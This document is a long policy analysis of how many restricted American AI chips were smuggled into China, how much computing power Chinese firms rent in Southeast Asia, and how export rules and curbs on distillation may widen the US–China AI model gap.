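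| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 18,000 | about 18,000 |

Epoch AI then corrects this list in both directions. Some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, so it counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips, and about 80 per cent of the result. It also assumes that investigators and journalists have found only about a quarter of all smuggling. Taking the middle of each range gives roughly

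(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 28,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 606,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain number thousands of times, has a median of 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI puts it at between 10 and 80 per cent. In the rough calculation, a rate of 80 per cent would lower the total to 189,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would raise it to 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent). It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other kinds of illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

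Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. This seems slightly too confident, since its interval starts at 290,000 and the Megaspeed chips may not have gone to China. Without them, the alleged diversions total about 170,000.

### Chips on sale in China

The second estimate starts from the sellers. Selling restricted American chips is legal within China, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In summer 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers and the New York Times nearly 100. Some sold a few dozen chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000.

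Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, with annual sales of between 204 and 12,000 chips each. The middle of both ranges, on a logarithmic scale, gives

75 × 1,565 ≈ 117,000 chips.

About 82 per cent of smuggled chips probably pass through such dealers, which raises the total to about 143,000. The resale estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers, so its range is very wide. Over two years, it has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

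Smuggling also seems to respond to the rules. In the three months after BIS restricted the H20, Chinese dealers sold at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times investigation described in PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Buyers who could no longer get the H20 legally had more reason to buy smuggled chips. Dealers at the time charged about 50 per cent more than the American price, whereas the B300 rack sold in China in October 2026 went for nearly five times the international price. The larger markup suggests that smuggled chips have become harder to get, though it comes from one sale of a newer product.

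Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips because indictments state specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is close to the higher of the two medians because both estimates have a long upper tail. An extremely high draw from either one raises the average a great deal, while an extremely low draw can lower it only a little. Averaging also narrows the interval, probably too much, because it treats the errors in the two estimates as independent when they share several cases and much of the same reporting.

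Trade statistics provide a check that does not rely on detected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much computing power per dollar as the Super Micro servers, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, such as how they record goods in transit, but a gap this large on a single route makes the low end of Epoch AI's interval seem less likely.

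### The earlier CNAS estimate

A year earlier, the Center for a New American Security had extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models.

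The gap between 140,000 and 660,000 mostly reflects the period and the unit. CNAS counted chips for one year, whereas Epoch AI's total covers two years and measures computing power. For 2024 alone the estimates are much closer:

| Smuggled in 2024 | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, median | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 90% interval | 17,000–772,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| H100-equivalents, median | 103,000 | 159,000 |

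Epoch AI estimates that about 25% more chips were diverted than CNAS does, with about 50% more computing power in total. The difference in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumed that about a sixth of the chips were A100s, an older model with about a third of the H100's power, while CNAS assumed that about a third were. Epoch AI's interval is narrower partly because it could use indictments that prosecutors filed after CNAS published its estimate.

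Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips was diverted to China in 2025, three times its figure for 2024. The number of chips rose by only two-thirds, but smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips.

These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CNAS's model inspired the resale half of Epoch AI's. A third estimate, by ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, was 452,000 H100-equivalents over the two years, but it also started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

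In one Institute for Progress scenario, smugglers take 4 per cent of American chips in 2026, which would be about 940,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, so the assumption is possible but high.

### Super Micro

In the largest diversion case to reach a court, prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and sent many of them on to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* and other reports identify the servers as Super Micro's. The indictment's only figure for diverted servers is at least $510 million worth, over a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

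One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and will go on trial in March 2027. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, but it dismissed some employees in August for breaking company rules, according to Fortune (2026). Sun's plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang did, or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

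According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the buyer was reportedly in Thailand and the final recipient was Alibaba, though Alibaba denies this. Exporters did not then need a licence to send AI chips to Thailand unless the buyer was a covered company, so no official had to approve the declared sale. It was still illegal to sell servers that they knew would go on to China.

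A licence application would have given officials a good chance of noticing a problem. According to the indictment, the buyer could not have stored or used the number of servers it was ordering. At the H100's power consumption, 80,000 chips need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling, so a licensing officer could have asked where the electricity would come from. The applicants might have lied, as Sun allegedly did to an American official inspecting the servers in December 2025. But that inspection came after the alleged diversions, whereas officials would have decided on a licence before the servers left.

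### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was at one point the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. The shipments contained at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are the ones in Epoch AI's list. They could be in China, in storage, or at a site the inventory did not cover.

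HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that Reuters later obtained internal records of contracts worth $13.3 billion. Some of the largest were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, and included a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems. The Apex contracts amended an agreement to supply computing power, so Apex seems to have been arranging to rent the systems rather than own them. The records do not show any hardware reaching China.

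On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS can list a company without a conviction. The Justice Department is leading a separate criminal investigation. Megaspeed says it has followed the law, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips.

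More direct evidence of restricted chips in China appeared in December, when the New York Times traced nearly 400 servers to three companies there with ties to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head (Zhao, Wee and colleagues, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*). Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 3,200 chips, a small part of the missing 50,000. These chips may not be among the missing ones, because Super Micro and Gigabyte made the servers, whereas Epoch AI understands that Megaspeed bought from Aivres and directly from Nvidia.

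Whether Megaspeed needed licences for its chips depended on who owned it. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that 7Road, a Chinese gaming firm with state investors, had set up Megaspeed as an offshore unit. If 7Road or another Chinese firm remained the ultimate parent, Megaspeed was a covered company and the chips needed licences, which BIS would presumably have refused. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Under country-wide licensing, officials would have had to determine who owned Megaspeed before the first large shipment, instead of leaving that to a seller with billions of dollars at stake. They could also have asked Megaspeed to account for its existing chips before approving more.

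### Aivres

Aivres makes servers in California and is an indirect subsidiary of the Chinese company IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in 2023, saying it had sought American technology for military supercomputers. In March 2025, BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries to the list, but not Aivres.

Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia, more than half of it computers with Blackwell chips and related Nvidia equipment. The New York Times calculated this from trade records in an investigation that appears in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*. The equipment went to companies that serve Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese firms. The records do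 not show that it entered China, so adding the $5.6 billion to estimates of smuggling would be a mistake. Megaspeed was one of the buyers, so its total partly overlaps with that of Aivres.

The same investigation describes a separate route that may have led to China. Other Inspur subsidiaries supplied a Malaysian electronics manufacturer, which sent servers to a new Chinese company called Maginfra. In six months Maginfra imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia, including over 1,500 at prices typical of advanced AI hardware. The customs entries do not list which chips the servers contained.

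The company-based rules did not stop Aivres. It was in California, so Nvidia's sales to it were not exports, whoever owned it. Aivres then exported to companies that BIS had not listed, in countries where exports needed no licence. BIS's suspended rule on majority-owned subsidiaries might not have helped either. Inspur owns only about a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. The Entity List also restricts what a company may receive from abroad more than what it may buy inside the United States.

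A licence requirement for the destination would have covered every one of these shipments. In one, Aivres sold 32 racks containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for roughly $100 million. Indosat already had a customer for them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. PC Gamer writes that the servers ended up in China, but it also quotes lawyers who considered the arrangement legal, which suggests that the servers stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely. A former assistant secretary of commerce said that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let officials examine the buyer. The size of the sale supports this, since it came to about 83 million TPP if each chip counts as a B200, three times what the rule would have let a buyer import in a year without a licence.

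### The first conviction and other charges

US prosecutors call the conviction of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, the first in an AI chip diversion case. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over a scheme to send $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and Hong Kong, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Investigators stopped many of the chips, and Epoch AI counts 1,776 that arrived.

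More licensing would not have helped here, because exports to China and Hong Kong already needed a licence and Hsu did not apply for one. The supplier was in North Carolina and Hao Global was in Texas, so no export official would have seen the domestic sale between them. A check by the supplier might have helped, since prosecutors say Hao Global was a shell company with almost no assets and received more than $50 million from sources with links to China.

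Other American cases were still only charges when the House Select Committee on the CCP listed them in April 2026. Prosecutors accused two people in California of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through Singapore and Malaysia, and four people linked to a Florida company of exporting chips through Malaysia and Thailand. They accused another three of trying to order 750 servers worth $170 million through companies in Thailand. Together with Aperia in Singapore, these cases show that the route through Southeast Asia did not depend on one or two large operators.

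### What Nvidia said about smuggling

Nvidia dismissed reports of smuggling for much of 2025. In May it called Anthropic's warnings "tall tales", and in July it told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

By then Nvidia had grounds for suspicion. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS had asked Nvidia in May for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June. The Financial Times found no sign that Nvidia knew its restricted products were being sold in China. But Nvidia's public statements were much more reassuring than its decision to stop selling to a major customer.

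Hsu's guilty plea became public in December 2025, and prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges in March 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then took a narrower position. On 1 December 2026 he told Congress that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, which could be true even if a great deal of smuggling took place. Two days later he told senators under oath that he thought smuggling was happening.

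Nvidia has formed an export control committee, plans to appoint a chief compliance officer, and requires tracking software from buyers abroad. It also removed a Chinese company, Century Litong, from its list of partners in late November, according to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*. Century Litong had become a partner, with preferential access to chips, four months after it was founded in 2023. It has indirect links to the firm that received the 28 Blackwell servers. Nvidia's supporters reply fairly that no manufacturer can follow every product after selling it, but Nvidia can control which partners it chooses.

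### Licensing by country or by company

More than 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions involved buyers or routes in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Investigators may have looked hardest there, but the pattern is very strong. Most buyers there had needed no licence for more than two years, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* notes, so licensing by company was the main safeguard on these routes before November 2026:

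| Case | Where the chips first went | Did that country need a licence? | Did the buyer's ownership require one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Reportedly Thailand | No | No Chinese parent reported |
| Megaspeed | Singapore and Malaysia | No | Yes, if its ultimate parent was Chinese |
| Aivres | Southeast Asia | No | Not for the sale to Aivres in California |
| Hao Global | China and Hong Kong | Yes | The destination already did |

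Under licensing by company, a seller that does not know a buyer is Chinese-owned does not apply for a licence, so officials never see the sale. Some openly Chinese-owned companies may also have bought chips without licences. BIS's reminder of May 2026 came amid questions about whether some Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had bought Blackwell chips this way, according to Quartz (2026).

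Listing companies by name also takes time. After the United States restricted the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, former Sugon executives started Nettrix, with much of the same technology and many of the same customers. BIS added Nettrix to the Entity List in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*.

Country-wide licensing solves the first problem because officials see every declared sale, including those to buyers who look harmless. It would have applied to the Super Micro, Megaspeed and Aivres shipments. But it cannot stop someone like Hsu who ignores the requirement, and buyers can move to a country not on the list. In an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says he expects that officials may have to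 look at other markets.

None of the main cases involved a buyer who obtained chips under a licence and then sent them to China. This gives licensing only limited support, because almost all the shipments to Southeast Asia needed no licence, which leaves few licensed shipments for comparison. The Gulf states have needed licences since 2023 and do not appear in the main cases, but the first large approvals there came only in November 2025.

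A licence application also helps only if officials recognise who the buyer may be connected to. In 2026 the Trump administration approved a licence for Maginfra to buy H200s, according to documents that the New York Times saw. Maginfra has no formal link to Inspur, but its office address is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and former Inspur employees invented many of the products it has patented.

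The new licence requirement for five countries exempts recipients with American headquarters. Read literally, this exemption would cover a Chinese-owned firm in California, such as Aivres, that brought chips into its own data centre in Malaysia. The firm would still need a licence under the company test, but only because its ultimate parent is in China.

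## What rented computing power adds to Chinese AI

Chinese companies also rent large numbers of American chips in data centres outside China. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model in Malaysia and fly home with it. At eight chips per server, they had rented about 2,400 chips. If these were H100s, that is three times the number a data centre can now rent to a Chinese company before its chip suppliers need a licence.

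### How much Chinese companies rent

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in October 2026 that rentals supply 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22 per cent, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. IFP puts rentals at about 1 million H100-equivalents out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. In a forecast made before the Remote Access Rule appeared, IFP expected rentals to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, almost a third, by the end of 2027.

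A month later the newsletter ChinaTalk put the rented share at about a fifth. The share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, if one counts only computing power that can train the most advanced models. Rented chips matter more for training such models because they tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. They are often better, too. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell use in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them.

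In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that rentals supplied more than a third of the total. The quantity of rented computing power has changed much less than the share:

| Estimate | Rented, H100-equivalents | Chinese total | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1 million | 2.8 million | over a third |
| IFP, October 2026 | about 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million | about a fifth |
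| ChinaTalk, November 2026, large clusters only | about 1.2 million | about 3.6 million | a third |

The last two totals follow from ChinaTalk's shares, assuming that nearly all rented chips are in large clusters. Part of the increase since April is real growth. A Chinese official quoted in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) said that AI computing power inside China grew by 146 per cent in the year to September. At that pace, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China in April would have grown to about 3 million by November, but its new figures imply 4.8 million. The rest of the change presumably comes from ChinaTalk's new model. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, published on 17 November, about a week before the new figure, still gave the rented share as two-fifths.

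*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026) points out that cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they track it. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the amount, and that analysis could only place it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The estimates that agree on about a million rely on much of the same public information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

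### Johor and Batam

Most of the rented capacity that researchers can locate is in Johor. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on large data centres to identify sites with Chinese or probably Chinese tenants, and found about 94 per cent of their computing power at three Johor sites. DayOne runs two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, so more than half of the rented computing power may be less than a year old.

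The main tenants in the region are Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand under contracts lasting five to seven years. But some operators included clauses that let them cut off a Chinese customer if American export controls changed, according to Mint. ChinaTalk notes that Oracle backed out of a deal with Tencent, reportedly for 100,000 chips over five years, shortly before the new rule appeared. US officials had raised concerns about the deal.

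Chinese companies rent elsewhere too. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. The White House had said the same earlier in the autumn.

### Months of compute delay

ChinaTalk has modelled how much the Remote Access Rule could delay Chinese developers. It measures compute delay, which is how many months later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of computing power with the rule than without it. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, whether in China or rented abroad.

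The biggest unknown is the share of rented computing power that the rule stops, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Each additional 10 percentage points adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028.

A rough calculation shows where a figure of this size comes from. The delay is the time that Chinese companies need to replace what they have lost, so it depends on the size of the loss and on how fast their other computing power grows. A tenth of today's rentals is 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3 per cent of the 3.6 million in large clusters. IFP's forecast implies that Chinese computing power grows by about 4.7 per cent a month, so Chinese companies could make up this loss in about three weeks. But they were planning to rent much more. If rentals would otherwise have grown to half of the total in large clusters, losing a tenth of them would mean losing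 5 per cent, and the delay would be

ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(1.047) ≈ 1.1 months.

The rule therefore hurts Chinese developers more if their rentals would have grown quickly without it. Forecasts of that growth differ. IFP expected rentals to almost triple by the end of 2027, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by ChinaTalk, expected the electrical capacity that large Chinese cloud companies lease abroad to only double by 2029. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

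Reach itself depends on how much of the rented computing power the rule covers, how much of that BIS licenses, and how much leaks past the controls. Suppose the rule covers 95 per cent, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of what it refuses reaches Chinese companies anyway. The reach is then

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 57 per cent,

and the delay is about six months, close to ChinaTalk's headline figure. If coverage were only 50 per cent, with the other numbers unchanged, reach would fall to 30 per cent and the delay to a little over three months.

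ChinaTalk estimates that the rule covers nearly all the rented computing power it can identify, except what qualifies for the recommender-system exemption. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies might move some of their rentals there. Approvals are hard to predict because BIS has promised case-by-case review without saying what it will consider. Operators in Southeast Asia expect licences to be difficult to get.

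Leakage could occur through intermediaries or smuggling. A single intermediary can handle a large amount of computing power. Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity from Bridge in Malaysia, enough to power about 54,000 H100s, not counting cooling. People in the industry also told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. Those chips would then be even further from American control than when they were rented out in Johor.

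### The short-video exemption

The exemption for recommender systems could matter more than any of these because of who rents computing power in Johor. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". According to ChinaTalk, this is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops some of China's most widely used AI models.

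BIS has limited the exemption to chips used only to rank, filter or suggest. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could still make it "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Even under a strict reading, ByteDance could run all its video recommendations on exempt chips in Johor and use more of its chips in China to train models. Checking every server in Johor would give BIS no control over this substitution, because those servers would be running only recommender systems, as the exemption requires.

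The 69 per cent is a share of DayOne's revenue, not of its AI chips, so it doesn't measure how much computing power could qualify. DayOne's customer may also use ordinary servers in its data centres for storage or video streaming.

### Does less computing power mean weaker models?

ChinaTalk's model measures only computing power, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between American and Chinese AI models to be narrower. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the computing power that Chinese developers rent. From how models have improved with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this should give American models a lead of about 13 months, but it observed a lead of only about 6.5 months.

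IFP's figures also give a rough idea of what rentals are worth. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power, not a fixed amount more. Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months works out at about 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the American advantage. If all rentals stopped at once and nothing replaced them, the lead would grow as follows:

| Share of Chinese developers' computing power that they rent | American advantage without rentals | Months added to the lead |
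|---|---|---|
| 24% | 21 times | 1.3 |
| 33% | 24 times | 1.9 |
| 50% | 32 times | 3.3 |

These numbers are much smaller than ChinaTalk's six months, but the two are compatible because the rule could delay Chinese computing power by half a year and Chinese models by much less. At 4.7 per cent growth a month, a developer six months behind schedule has about a quarter less computing power than it would have had, which sets its models back by only about 1.3 months. Models also improve for other reasons, such as better algorithms and data.

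The calculation treats Chinese developers as sharing one stock of chips. A company that rents most of its chips would lose far more than average, and it might also have the best model.

The table also leaves out any computing power that American companies would gain by replacing Chinese tenants. Southeast Asian operators that lose Chinese tenants need new ones, and James Chai of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told the Wall Street Journal that only American firms have enough demand to replace them. The Singaporean cloud company Aolani, whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027. A million extra H100-equivalents would still be a modest addition for American developers, who already have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals.

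### Learning from a stronger model

IFP attributes the missing half of the American lead to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers usually begin by training a language model to imitate text from the internet. American companies then improve it through reinforcement learning, an expensive method in which the model experiments with problems until it finds solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now spend more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A distiller avoids much of that cost by asking the finished model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers and, if available, the reasoning behind them.

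Distillation can produce large gains. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. IFP used DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that the technique recovers about 6.5 months for Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours equates this with giving them four times as many chips, which fits the arithmetic above because four times is two doublings.

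Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. But experiments on small models are weak evidence about the most capable models. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that a stronger model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a weaker model's earlier training and do not always improve it. It adds that distillation at scale takes substantial computing power, so it cannot fully replace chips.

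Chinese developers also gain from being second in ways that don't require access to American models. They can read about a successful technique, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. Epoch AI's analysis of how smaller laboratories keep up cites a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. But Epoch doubts that these advantages are enough to make up for a large shortage of chips.

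The way the gap is measured may explain part of the missing lead. Estimates usually count from the day a model becomes public, but American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article on slowing down adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, which would leave about 4.5 months instead of 6.5 for distillation and other factors to explain.

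Another explanation is how each country divides its chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued in 2025 that what matters is the computing power in a single project, and that China could catch up by concentrating its chips better. IFP's comparison of leading developers only partly answers this, because it adds several companies together, and one of them may have much more computing power than the rest.

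### Anthropic and OpenAI close the door

American companies began to restrict distillation at about the same time as Washington restricted rentals. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) among those responsible. It attributed 151 million of the exchanges to Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. It has a commercial interest in the subject, though it may also lose 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue by turning these customers away.

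Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round the new safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. It also describes research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also gives less protection in programming, because customers have to see the code and the actions the model takes. Chinese developers can test that code automatically and train on whatever works.

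If the safeguards against distillation work, chips will matter more, because Chinese developers will have to do more of the expensive reinforcement learning themselves. On IFP's figures, ending distillation would add far more to the American lead than ending rentals, but ending both would leave Chinese developers without enough computing power to replace distillation.

### Moonshot, Z.AI and ByteDance

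Moonshot seems to be the most exposed of the well-known developers. It trains its models on rented computing power and prefers foreign providers, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. One source thought Kimi K4 might then not appear until around the middle of 2027, and said that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall.

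That is a much larger effect than the average in the table, as expected for a company that rents so heavily. It is also a worst-case forecast. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies but data centres can seek licences, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* mentions reports that Moonshot has also given up a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

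Z.AI's delay is harder to attribute. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' sources said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the rental rule could now push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation first hurt the refinement of existing models, while limits on rentals hurt the very large training runs behind a new flagship. With both in force, a late release alone is not enough to show which one caused the delay.

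ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would no longer distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he wanted to avoid angering the White House and believed that a company that copies Claude can close the gap but will struggle to get ahead. Zhang accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. ByteDance can accept this because it earns money from its other businesses, but a developer that gives up distillation needs more computing power. The rental rule may therefore hurt ByteDance's model-building more than its wealth would suggest, unless the recommender exemption protects much of what it rents.

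DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei to run their models on its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

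### The gap in late 2026

Most measurements in 2026 put Chinese models between four and eight months behind. The four-month estimate comes from Mozilla, which promotes open models, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes. The eight-month estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. McGuire cited a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3 in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI gives a longer-run average.

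| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models over several years | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, several fields | about 8 months |
| US and UK governments, summer 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber capabilities | about 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| IFP, October 2026 | Best models, dozens of tests | about 6.5 months |

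In the most recent comparison, from late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In September, open models had been within a few points of the leader on the same index. Some of that change comes from new American models and some from changes to the index's tests. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

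None of these figures measures the effect of the Remote Access Rule. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro before the rule took effect, and existing rentals can continue without a licence until 17 February 2027. The first flagship models to show the effect will probably appear later in 2027. Even then, researchers will have to separate the rule's effect from the effects of the crackdown on distillation and of whatever American developers release in the meantime.

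### Serving users, and military use

Developers need chips to run models as well as to train them, but tests of the best models don't measure this need. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot came close to the limit of its servers and stopped taking new subscribers while it added capacity, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. With too few rented chips, Chinese companies could lose customers and revenue even if their models' test scores stayed the same. A shortage could also slow the spread of AI through the Chinese economy. Chan's testimony to Congress describes that spread as a higher priority for Chinese policymakers than building the most capable model, and lists efficiency and the use of AI in physical machines among their other aims.

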